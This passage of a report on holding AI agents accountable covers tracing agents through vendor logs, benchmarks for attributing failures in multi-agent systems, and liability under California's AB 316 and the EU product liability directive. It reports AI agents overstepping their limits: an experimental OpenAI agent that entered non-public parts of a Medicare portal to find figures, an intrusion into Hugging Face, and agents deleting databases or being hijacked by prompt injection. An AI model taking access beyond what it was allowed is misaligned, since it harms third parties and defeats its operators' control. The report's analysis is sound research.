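The ruling concerned phones, and nobody yet knows how courts will apply it to AI. Before the decision, Pfefferkorn (2026) argued in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that a federal statute on stored communications already requires a warrant for prompts and responses, and predicted years of litigation whatever the court decided. A search for KX-4471-PLUM should be relatively easy to defend, since the police invented the string and sent it to one suspect. A search for semantic canaries looks more like a geofence warrant, because the vendor has to classify the content of everybody's sessions and may return several accounts whose owners have done nothing wrong.

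Canaries on public pages could be even more intrusive. A government could put one on a protest group's website and ask vendors to identify the operators of the agents that read it. Authentication would not prevent this, because a registered police force could make the request through the proper channel. A judge or the vendor would have to refuse it. Google complied with geofence warrants until they made up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, then changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. AI vendors that receive too many requests might do the same, which would also end legitimate traces.

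### Agents without a vendor

If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, there is no vendor, and the canary enters only the operator's own log, if there is one. Better signals would not change this. Self-hosting is practical for serious work, as Hugging Face's own investigation in July showed. But use of an open-weight model can still be traceable, because many operators rent one from a hosting company, which can search its logs just as a developer can.

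If every vendor reports that it found nothing, the operator may be hosting the model itself, but it is also possible that the agent never read the canary, the signals were lost, or the operator's vendor keeps no content. Investigators then have to rely on older kinds of evidence, such as payments, domain registrations and the network addresses the agent used. If courts and vendors made tracing routine, the most determined operators would have another reason to host their own models. Tracing would still help find careless operators and honest ones who do not know what their agent is doing, and these may well be the majority.

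### From an account to a person

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes an identity system for agents in China, requires two separately verifiable links, one from the act to the agent and one from the agent to a person or organisation that can be held legally responsible. A canary match shows only that a session under a certain account read the planted text at about a certain time, which establishes neither link. To connect that session to the scam, the police need their own record of the correspondence, which shows that the agent that had been writing to the teacher answered the message containing the reference.

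The account holder may be the scammer, or a company whose credentials the scammer stole. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse of its models involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of business customers. The account might also belong to a software company whose product uses the model and serves thousands of users through one account, in which case only that company can tell which user was responsible. Or it might belong to an honest operator whose agent was hijacked through prompt injection. A scammer may also spread a campaign over several accounts, and a single match reveals only one of them.

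Payment details and login addresses can help distinguish these possibilities, and the ChatGPT warrant covered names, addresses and payment data as well as conversations. If the account belongs to a company, investigators also need the company's own audit records to learn which employee or customer started the agent and what they asked it to do.

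## Finding which agent in a team caused a failure

Several agents may share a job, with one planning it, another searching the web and a third writing the answer. *Failure attribution* means finding which agent caused a failure and at which step. Developers mainly want to know this so they can fix the system. It also matters for accountability, because different people may have written each agent's instructions or chosen its tools.

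AI models are now fairly good at finding which agent caused a failure in short runs, but bad at it in long ones. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) each compared a new method with older ones. Their tests used Who&When, a benchmark from 2025; its successor, *Who&When Pro*; and LongRCA, which has much longer runs. In every test below, the new method most often found the exact step that caused the failure.

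| Test | Runs | Tested by | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (text only) | 300, of which 89 count for the agent score | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

When Who&When appeared, the best scores on it were 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step that caused it. LongRCA is probably a better guide to a serious investigation because its runs average 156 steps. That is still far fewer than the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered after the July intrusion.

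### The decisive error

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues built Who&When from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems. Who&When includes one log from each, and these logs average 8.7 steps. The other 58 logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average 51.6 steps. Human experts read every log and discussed it over several rounds until they agreed on which agent caused the failure, at which step and why.

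They were looking for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z(i)=1$ if the run would have succeeded with step $i$ corrected and the later steps free to change as a result. The decisive step is then

$$i^* = \min\{\,i : Z(i)=1\,\}.$$

Deng and colleagues describe one of the logs, in which a team had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12 an agent called WebSurfer fetched a table that correctly put *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16 an agent called Assistant compared the rankings and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead. At step 19 the team answered five, but the correct count was six. Correcting either step 16 or step 19 would have fixed the answer, so the earlier one, step 16, is the decisive error.

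Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a language model find the decisive error in a log. In the simplest, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step in one answer. In the second, it reads the log from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has happened yet, without knowing whether a later agent will correct a mistake. In the third, the model decides which half of the log contains the error, discards the other half and repeats. This takes only six decisions for a 64-step log, but the model cannot recover from a wrong one.

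The best result for naming the agent, 53.5%, came from reading everything at once, while the best result for naming the step, 14.2%, came from going step by step. When Luo and colleagues reran the methods on Who&When with one recent model, going step by step used about 111,000 tokens per log, compared with 8,400 for reading everything at once and 14,700 for halving.

### What has improved since 2025

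Better models alone have not solved the problem. Deng and colleagues reran the simplest method with three models from 2026, and it found the exact step that caused the failure in only 15% to 18% of the Who&When logs. Their method has the model work out which steps used information from which earlier ones. The method then picks out suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and whether it was corrected.

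This matters less to an investigator who will read the surrounding steps anyway. With one of the three models, the simplest method came within three steps of the right answer in 72.8% of logs, and the new method did so in 69.0%.

Knowing where an agent got its information does not show whether the agent misused it. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and this error carried through to the final answer. Giving the model a map of which agents relied on which helped on some test sets but not on others. Checking at selected handoffs whether the receiving agent had used its source properly added between 2.4 and 3.4 percentage points on all four test sets examined.

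A model's internal activations can also contain more information about the error than its answers do. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small open-weight model. The classifier identified the right step in 47.6% of the shorter logs, while the model identified it in at most 14.3% when asked. However, the classifier was trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so some of its advantage may come from patterns in how the experts labelled them.

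Those labels are open to dispute. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the experts judged what a correction would have done, and that nobody reran the systems to check. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that low scores largely reflect the design of the benchmarks, and it allows for several steps contributing to one failure.

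*Who&When Pro* avoids the labelling problem by planting errors. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, inserts one mistake and lets the run fail, which produced 12,326 failures with a known origin. But planted errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the simplest method located about 70% of them. Some of the data also revealed which step was planted. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs by one team of agents, the planted step was the only one that disagreed with the team's progress ledger. They removed the ledger entries that revealed it before testing.

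### Changing one step and running it again

Replay tests a diagnosis more directly, by correcting the suspected step and letting the system run on. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this to score AI models as diagnosticians. A model reads a failed run by a single agent, then chooses a step $t$ and an action $a'$ to replace the original action $a_t$. The software restores the situation just before that step, carries out $a'$ and lets the same agent continue. It does this five times, then another five times with the original action as a control. If $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

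$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t).$$

If the corrected run succeeds in four of five attempts and the control in one, the correction scores 60 percentage points. The control is needed because agents sometimes recover by luck. An agent with a 20% chance of recovering on each attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, even if the correction is useless.

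Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office. The best score was 51.3 points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. A successful repair shows that the run could still have been saved at that step, but not that the step contained the earliest mistake. In the film example, replacing the answer at step 19 would earn full marks.

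Replay can also show how often an agent fails because of what it inherited. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the code was reset to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

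Restoring the situation exactly is difficult because language models generate text partly at random, and tools sometimes fail at random too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated task and continued from each with a fixed program instead of an AI model. Although the saved copies were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

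The copies had left out only the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every difference disappeared. Five copies of the same state had agreed with one another throughout, so an investigator has to compare copies with the original run, not just with each other, to detect this problem. With a hosted model, an outsider may be unable to restore the random numbers, and then has to repeat each version many times and compare success rates.

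Effects outside the system are harder to undo. Canale and Soulis could restore their retailer perfectly because it existed only as data. An investigator replaying the office leak can't unsend the email or return an outside service to the state it was in that day, so the replay needs simulated versions, which may behave differently from the real ones. Editing only what the agents read can also create a situation that could never have occurred. For example, if an agent deleted a file by mistake and the investigator removes that mistake from the conversation without restoring the file, later agents will find the file missing with no record of its deletion.

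When the agents belong to several companies, there may be no one who can restore them all for a replay. Reid and colleagues warn that controls have the same limit, because failures can arise between organisations' agents where no single organisation's controls reach. Laboratory replays may still help in such cases, because they can produce data for training a model that only has to read a log. *AgenTracer* used replays and planted faults to train a small model of this kind, which beat much larger models of its time on the Who&When benchmark.

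### Recovering authorship from the text alone

All these methods need a log. If only the team's final text survives, an investigator may not know which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes *implicit execution tracing*, which marks each agent's text as the agent writes it.

Every agent has a secret key. Before the model picks each token, the key makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, in a pattern that depends on the preceding words. A reader notices nothing, but an auditor with a register of the keys can calculate how well each token $j$ fits the key of agent $a$. A single token proves almost nothing, so the auditor averages these scores, $x_j(a)$, over a window of $w$ tokens that starts at token $t$:

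$$\frac{x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + \dots + x_{t+w-1}(a)}{w}.$$

The agent with the highest average score probably wrote that stretch, and a lasting change in the scores suggests that another agent took over.

In dialogues between four, five or six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from unmarked text got no more than about 32% right. Existing watermarks, adapted so that each agent had its own, reached 74% to 84%, so the new method's advantage is fairly small. The marks had no clear effect on how well a small model solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

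The results were much weaker when Nian and colleagues used the recovered names to attribute failures in Who&When. With the agents' names in the log, the best of the three original methods found the responsible agent in 54.2% of cases. This fell to 24.5% when the names were removed and the tracer restored them, and to at most 4.2% without tracing. The marks therefore help, but 24.5% may be no better than picking an agent at random, since Liao and colleagues report that random guessing is right 29.1% of the time on the benchmark's shorter logs and 12.0% on the longer ones.

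The method also requires each agent to apply its own key honestly, and the tests did not cover an operator who removes the marks or forges another agent's. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks. They are of little use for much of what agents do, because a text watermark is largely lost when software turns the model's output into a tool call, as *TRACE* (2026) points out. In the office case, the marks might show which agent drafted the email but not which one ran the customer query. When an agent restates another's mistake in its own words, it puts its own mark on the mistake.

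### When several agents could have prevented the failure

The decisive error is a single step, but a failure may need several agents to go wrong together. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases, the *degree of responsibility*. It is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make this contribution decisive. Something that contributed in no way scores 0.

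Their example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, no voter could have changed the result alone. Five others would have to switch first, making it 6 to 5, so $k=5$ and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, every voter in the majority could have changed the result alone, so $k=0$ and each scores 1. The scores add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they aren't shares of a total and nobody could use them directly to divide a bill for damages.

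Suppose the office agent's draft goes to three checking agents, and all three approve it. How responsible each one is depends on the rule for stopping an email:

- **One objection is enough.** Any checker could have stopped the email alone, so each scores 1.
- **Two must object.** One other checker would have had to object first, so each scores 1/2.
- **All three must object.** Two others would have had to object first, so each scores 1/3.

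More generally, if it takes $b$ objections to stop an email and only $x$ agents objected, each agent that approved it scores $1/(b-x)$. Under majority voting, if all the checkers approve, each one's score is therefore lower when there are more of them. The score is 1/6 with 11 checkers, as in the election, and 1/51 with 101.

If at least two of these checkers had to object to stop the email, correcting one approval would not have stopped it. Who&When's definition would therefore count none of the approvals as a decisive error, even though the checking failed completely.

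The calculation also assumes that each checker could decide differently from the others. If all 11 run on the same model with the same instructions, they are likely to make the same mistake. If a different model would have caught the leak, the person at the company who chose this setup would score 1, because that one choice was decisive, while each checker scores 1/6. An investigator who included only the agents in the calculation would miss that person's responsibility.

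### From the agent to a person

In the film example, the failure is traced to Assistant, which misread the table. Assistant is a role in the team, and it may well run on the same model as WebSurfer, under the same operator. From the attribution, the operator can see what to fix, but it doesn't by itself establish that a different person is responsible than if WebSurfer had made the mistake.

Choosing the earliest error is also partly a decision about what each agent should have done. If one agent writes a faulty draft and another, whose only job is to catch faults, misses the problem, correcting either mistake might save the result. The benchmark's rule assigns the failure to the writer, but a manager might reasonably worry more about the checker. Liao and colleagues' system settles close cases with fixed principles, including one for choosing between the agent that made a plan and the agent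 that carried it out. These principles may be sensible, but applying different ones to the same log could put the blame on a different agent.

The log also leaves out decisions that people made before the run. Suppose a manager gives the team in the office case access to every customer's records when it needs only one customer's. The searching agent retrieves them all, the drafting agent copies some into the email, and the checkers approve it. An attribution method would probably identify the drafting agent as the cause, and replaying the run would not reveal the manager's decision.

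Nian and colleagues suggest in *Auditable Agents* that when several agents produce an outcome together, the auditor should look for the whole network of interactions that contributed to it instead of a single chain. If those agents belong to different companies, the auditor also needs the delegation records that connect each agent to its principal. With this network, the auditor would know whose instructions, permissions and checks to examine, and which staff to interview about them.

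## Laws that decide who pays: California's AB 316 and the European Union's product liability directive

Once investigators know which agent failed and who set it up, someone still has to decide whether that person deserves blame and who should pay for the damage. Some philosophers think nobody deserves blame for the harm certain machines cause. Matthias gave this problem its current name in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

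### Matthias's argument and the reply to it

Matthias argues that a person can fairly be held responsible for an act only if she controlled it, meaning she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because nobody expects a candle to explode.

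Matthias argued that learning machines undermine this arrangement for five reasons:

1. Programmers no longer write the machine's behaviour line by line. They train a system whose contents they cannot read or check for errors.
2. The surroundings in which the machine works then shape its behaviour further.
3. To adapt, the machine has to keep learning by trial and error while in use, so it will make mistakes even if nobody built it badly.
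4. People often cannot supervise it, because it knows more than they do, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for such an event, since nobody had enough control over it.

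The usual reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine and can be held responsible for that choice. The manufacturer could not foresee this delay, but it knew that the lift would sometimes behave oddly. Matthias partly conceded this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He called that a different point, and added that there might not have been a safe alternative.

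That may be true of lifts in a ninety-floor tower, but it is less convincing for an office agent, because an employer can let the agent read a database without letting it delete anything, or use a gateway like Aegis to hold each deletion until a person approves it. The second reason fits today's agents very well, since any text an agent reads can redirect it. The third fits them imperfectly, because the model inside an agent usually stays the same while the agent works.

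The reply is more convincing when the employer was careless than when it was careful. Suppose an employer tested its agent, limited its permissions and kept backups, and the agent still did damage. Blaming the employer would be harsh, but making it pay might not be. Matthias mostly treated moral responsibility and liability together, whereas the law often separates them. For instance, the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for a bite without having done anything wrong.

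### An airline and its chatbot

Companies have had little success blaming their software. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

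Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

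Air Canada supplied no information about the chatbot, so Rivers reached this decision using Moffatt's screenshot, without learning how the chatbot worked or why it had given that answer. The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers therefore drew an *adverse inference* (an assumption that a party has withheld evidence because it would not help its case) and accepted Moffatt's figure.

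A German court reasoned similarly in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). Both cases concerned statements that a company had shown to the public under its own name. But someone harmed by an agent's action may have no screenshot and may not know whose agent it was.

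### What AB 316 rules out

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46* to state law. The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording is broad enough to cover the developer, the vendor, the operator and perhaps the employee who gave the agent its instructions.

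The Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, reported no example of this defence succeeding. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) described the defence as theoretical and unlikely to work. So the law probably changes fewer outcomes than its publicity suggests. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

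Under AB 316, the person suing still has to prove every element of an existing claim, so the law does not decide who pays. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) illustrates this with a negligence example. A company sells navigation software for self-driving cars but skips some safety tests to save money. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian.

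The pedestrian has to prove her losses, that the company breached its duty of care by testing too little, and that this breach was a substantial factor in the collision. The company can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the software accelerated autonomously, but it can still argue that the car's manufacturer should have fitted a manual override.

Defendants can also still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would in effect create strict liability, with no need to show fault. The Assembly committee disagreed because the bill left the grounds of liability unchanged. In September 2025, the Senate amended the bill to state that other defences remain available.

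That amendment left it unclear which arguments about foreseeability a defendant can make. An operator might argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen that an agent asked to tidy a folder would delete a database. The statute allows evidence about foreseeability, yet the Assembly's final analysis still describes the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably as one the bill "seeks to foreclose". Arguments about foreseeability are hard to separate from arguments about autonomy, because an agent's autonomy is often why nobody foresaw what it did.

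Courts will have to decide how far defendants can still argue that an agent's conduct was unforeseeable. That argument may persuade fewer juries after the incidents of 2026. Monroy warns operators in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as a sign of inadequate safeguards.

No published ruling appears to have applied AB 316 yet. An early test could come from twelve cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court coordinated in February, described in the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. The suit over the Hugging Face intrusion could also test the law, but the statute covers only harm to the plaintiff, and the group that sued OpenAI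 was not the company that OpenAI's agents broke into.

### Strict liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, whether it runs on the customer's machine or on a vendor's servers. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

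A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer cannot avoid this standard by listing everything that might go wrong. The directive's preamble also addresses Matthias's problem almost directly, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

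If one company builds an agent on another's model, the model may count as a component. When a defect in the model makes the whole agent defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and neither can exclude this liability by contract. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplied it commercially. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

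The manufacturer has a defence if the best scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This reopens the responsibility gap slightly, since the developer of a new kind of agent might argue that nobody could have discovered its flaw. The defence looks weak for prompt injection or unauthorised deletion, which are well known. Member states may remove the defence for certain types of product.

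The directive's rules on evidence could matter more than its definition of a defect. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order has to be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but a court can require the defendant to compile scattered records into a new document and make it understandable. Five situations then lead the court to presume part of the case:

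| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement, for example by lacking a logging function that the law requires | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, like a glass bottle that explodes | The product was defective |
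| The product was defective, and defects of that kind typically cause such damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant has shown that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The last one suits AI cases well, because the claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

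There is no case law under the directive yet. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until the same date to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, its residents may have to wait to sue companies under the new rules, because one private party normally cannot use a directive to sue another until it is in national law. Older products stay under the previous directive from 1985. An agent already on sale could come under the new rules if a software update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

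In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue operators for carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that an operator was careless therefore still depend on each country's own rules.

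### Which agents need a log by law

The presumption about missing logs applies only where some other law requires logging. In Europe the main such law is the AI Act, whose logging duties cover systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, roughly the operator.

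Six months is short, given that the product liability directive generally lets people bring claims for ten years after a product reaches the market. Article 12 is also vague about what a log must contain. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified the results. For other uses, a log might omit the approver's name, and then nobody could check whether a rule about who may approve was followed. Article 12 doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident either.

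These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Most of the agents described so far would not have to keep logs even then. The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, so acting without approval does not by itself make an agent high-risk. An office agent is probably high-risk if it screens job applicants, but probably not just because it can empty a mail server. Shopping and coding agents usually are not high-risk either. The Act also exempts most testing done before a system reaches the market, so it would probably not have covered the evaluation that led to July's intrusion at Hugging Face, even if OpenAI had run it in Europe.

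### A deleted database and no record

Suppose a firm manages files for its clients, including a wine importer. An employee asks the firm's office agent to clear out old files, and the agent deletes the importer's customer database, which costs $100,000 to rebuild. The firm kept no audit record. The importer's server shows only that someone used the firm's credentials to delete the database at 15:10.

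In California, the importer could sue the firm for negligence, and AB 316 would prevent the firm from arguing that the agent acted on its own. The importer might use the configuration and staff testimony to show that the firm had given the agent permission to delete live data without approval. If that was careless and the agent made the deletion, the case is fairly strong. A court could still reduce the award because the importer had no backup. If it assigned 30% of the fault to the importer, the firm would owe $70,000.

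The missing record matters if the firm denies that its agent deleted the database. An employee or an intruder could have used the same credentials, and the importer has the burden of proof. Failing to keep a log may have been careless, but it did not cause the deletion. A court might draw an adverse inference, as Rivers did in *Moffatt*, though the party in that case failed to produce evidence without explaining why, and a firm that never recorded anything at least has an explanation. It would help the importer to sue under its contract too, because it could then win by showing that the firm had failed to keep the data safe, whoever or whatever deleted it.

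Under the European directive, the importer would have no claim. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes, so even a self-employed wine dealer could not claim for a customer list. The firm may not be open to a claim either, because the directive makes manufacturers, importers and certain others in the supply chain liable, but not a business that merely uses a product. If the firm had built the agent for its own use, however, it would count as the manufacturer.

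Now suppose the client is a retired man and the database contains his family records and photographs. He can claim against the company that made the agent if he cannot restore the files for free. He can easily prove the loss. To show a defect, he would ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, but it can disclose only what it has, and the record he needs never existed. The directive leaves it to national law whether he can request evidence from third parties, such as the firm.

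The presumption about logging would not help him, because no law required this agent to have a logging function. Even if one had, the agent might have had a logging function that the firm never switched on, which would be the firm's failure and not a defect in the product. He could argue that deleting a family archive is an obvious malfunction, like the exploding bottle, but if the employee told the agent to delete everything in the folder, it may have worked as intended. His best hope is probably the presumption for excessive difficulty, which requires him to show only that a defect was likely. If he succeeds, the firm's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes him.

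This case helps test Nian and colleagues' claim that accountability is impossible without auditability, because strict liability can make a company pay even when nobody has reconstructed why the agent acted as it did. The directive also suggests that a court may find a product defective because another from the same production series was defective. If courts treated every copy of a model version as one series, one well-documented failure could help many later claimants who have no records. But someone still has to establish that the product caused the harm, which for software often requires some record.

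The result also gives the wrong party a reason to improve, because the manufacturer pays while the firm that kept no record may pay nothing under the directive. The court would not have found out whether the employee's instruction, the firm's permissions or the model led to the deletion, so the same thing could happen to another client.

The directive would do even less in some of this report's earlier cases, because it does not cover privacy infringements or purely financial losses by themselves. It would not compensate the customers whose details appeared in the office email or the user whose agent paid $140 for shoes. The customers might have a claim under European data-protection law, which the directive does not change.

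### Other ways to decide who pays

Because the directive mostly doesn't cover operators and AB 316 adds no new ground for suing them, some lawyers and legislators want broader rules. In late September 2026, US senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

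Under agency law, an employer has to pay for an employee's wrongful acts on the job, even if the employer was careful. Courts could treat an AI agent like an employee, and the wine importer would then not have to prove that the firm had chosen the agent's permissions badly.

Courts would find it harder to decide where an agent's job ends. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wondered whether the owners of a rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties. Delegation credentials would provide evidence of that scope, but an operator could then define it narrowly and deny responsibility for everything else. Courts do not usually let an employer escape liability just because it had forbidden the harmful act, and they would need a similar rule for agents. They would also have to decide what counts as wrongdoing by software that has no intentions and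 owes no duties.

**Strict liability for operators.** Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to others. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose an agent earns its operator $45,000 a year, reasonable precautions cost $20,000, and the agent still causes an average of $30,000 of harm to other people. Under negligence, a careful operator does not pay for that harm, so its profit is

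$$45{,}000 - 20{,}000 = 25{,}000,$$

and it runs the agent. Under strict liability it also pays for the harm, which gives

$$45{,}000 - 20{,}000 - 30{,}000 = -5{,}000.$$

The operator then has a reason to leave the agent switched off, which is the better outcome because the agent's total cost to everyone is more than it earns.

However, the operator may be unable to reduce the remaining risk if it comes from a model the operator cannot inspect. The developer could fix the model for every customer but would have less reason to do so if operators paid for all the harm. An operator could try to recover the money from the developer, but it would need good records to show that the model caused the failure. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to reconstruct the failure, but the companies might still have to do so to settle which of them should pay.

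A right to compensation is worth little if the operator is bankrupt. Many countries require drivers to have insurance for this reason, and compulsory insurance for AI agents would protect people harmed by small operators' agents. Insurers could also charge less to operators that limit their agents' permissions and keep tamper-evident records, which would encourage auditability without a regulator having to inspect every agent. Matthias noted that insurance and taxation already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

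Insurers might struggle to price the risk, because many agents run on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a claim in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and the number will rarely be below 80 or above 120. If one flaw makes all the agents fail together, the insurer might have no claims in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. The long-run average is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer. A scammer would not buy a policy, so victims of untraceable agents would need a separate compensation fund.

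In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. Companies are already legal persons and can own property and appear in court. An agent with the same status and its own funds could compensate a victim even if nobody could find its operator. The victim could also sue the agent when several companies had contributed to what it did and none was clearly at fault.

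The main objection to legal personhood for agents is that the people who profit from them could escape responsibility. The Senate Rules Committee quoted the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that personhood might let these people avoid liability for what they had created. Pope Leo XIV similarly told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. Defenders could reply that companies also shield their owners, which the law accepts in return for rules on capital and directors' duties. But a court can question and punish a company's directors, and an agent might have none. An agent with no money in its account also could not compensate anyone. If the law required the operator to fund the account in advance, the operator would still be paying, and compulsory insurance could achieve the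 same result without creating a new legal person.

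## The Australian Medicare breach: reporting an agent's act across a border

A liability law helps only victims who know that something has happened to them. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but nobody in Australia noticed when, three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, without permission. OpenAI was again the developer, vendor and operator, and it held the records. The Australian government learned of the breach only when OpenAI emailed an agency in September, and probably no law required OpenAI to do so.

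### Eighty-four days

The agent was working on a research exercise. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI gives its models the kind of questions users might ask, and this one was about government spending per person on skin medicines in Victorian communities. OpenAI ran the experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. This happened on 18 June in California, which was before dawn on 19 June in Australia.

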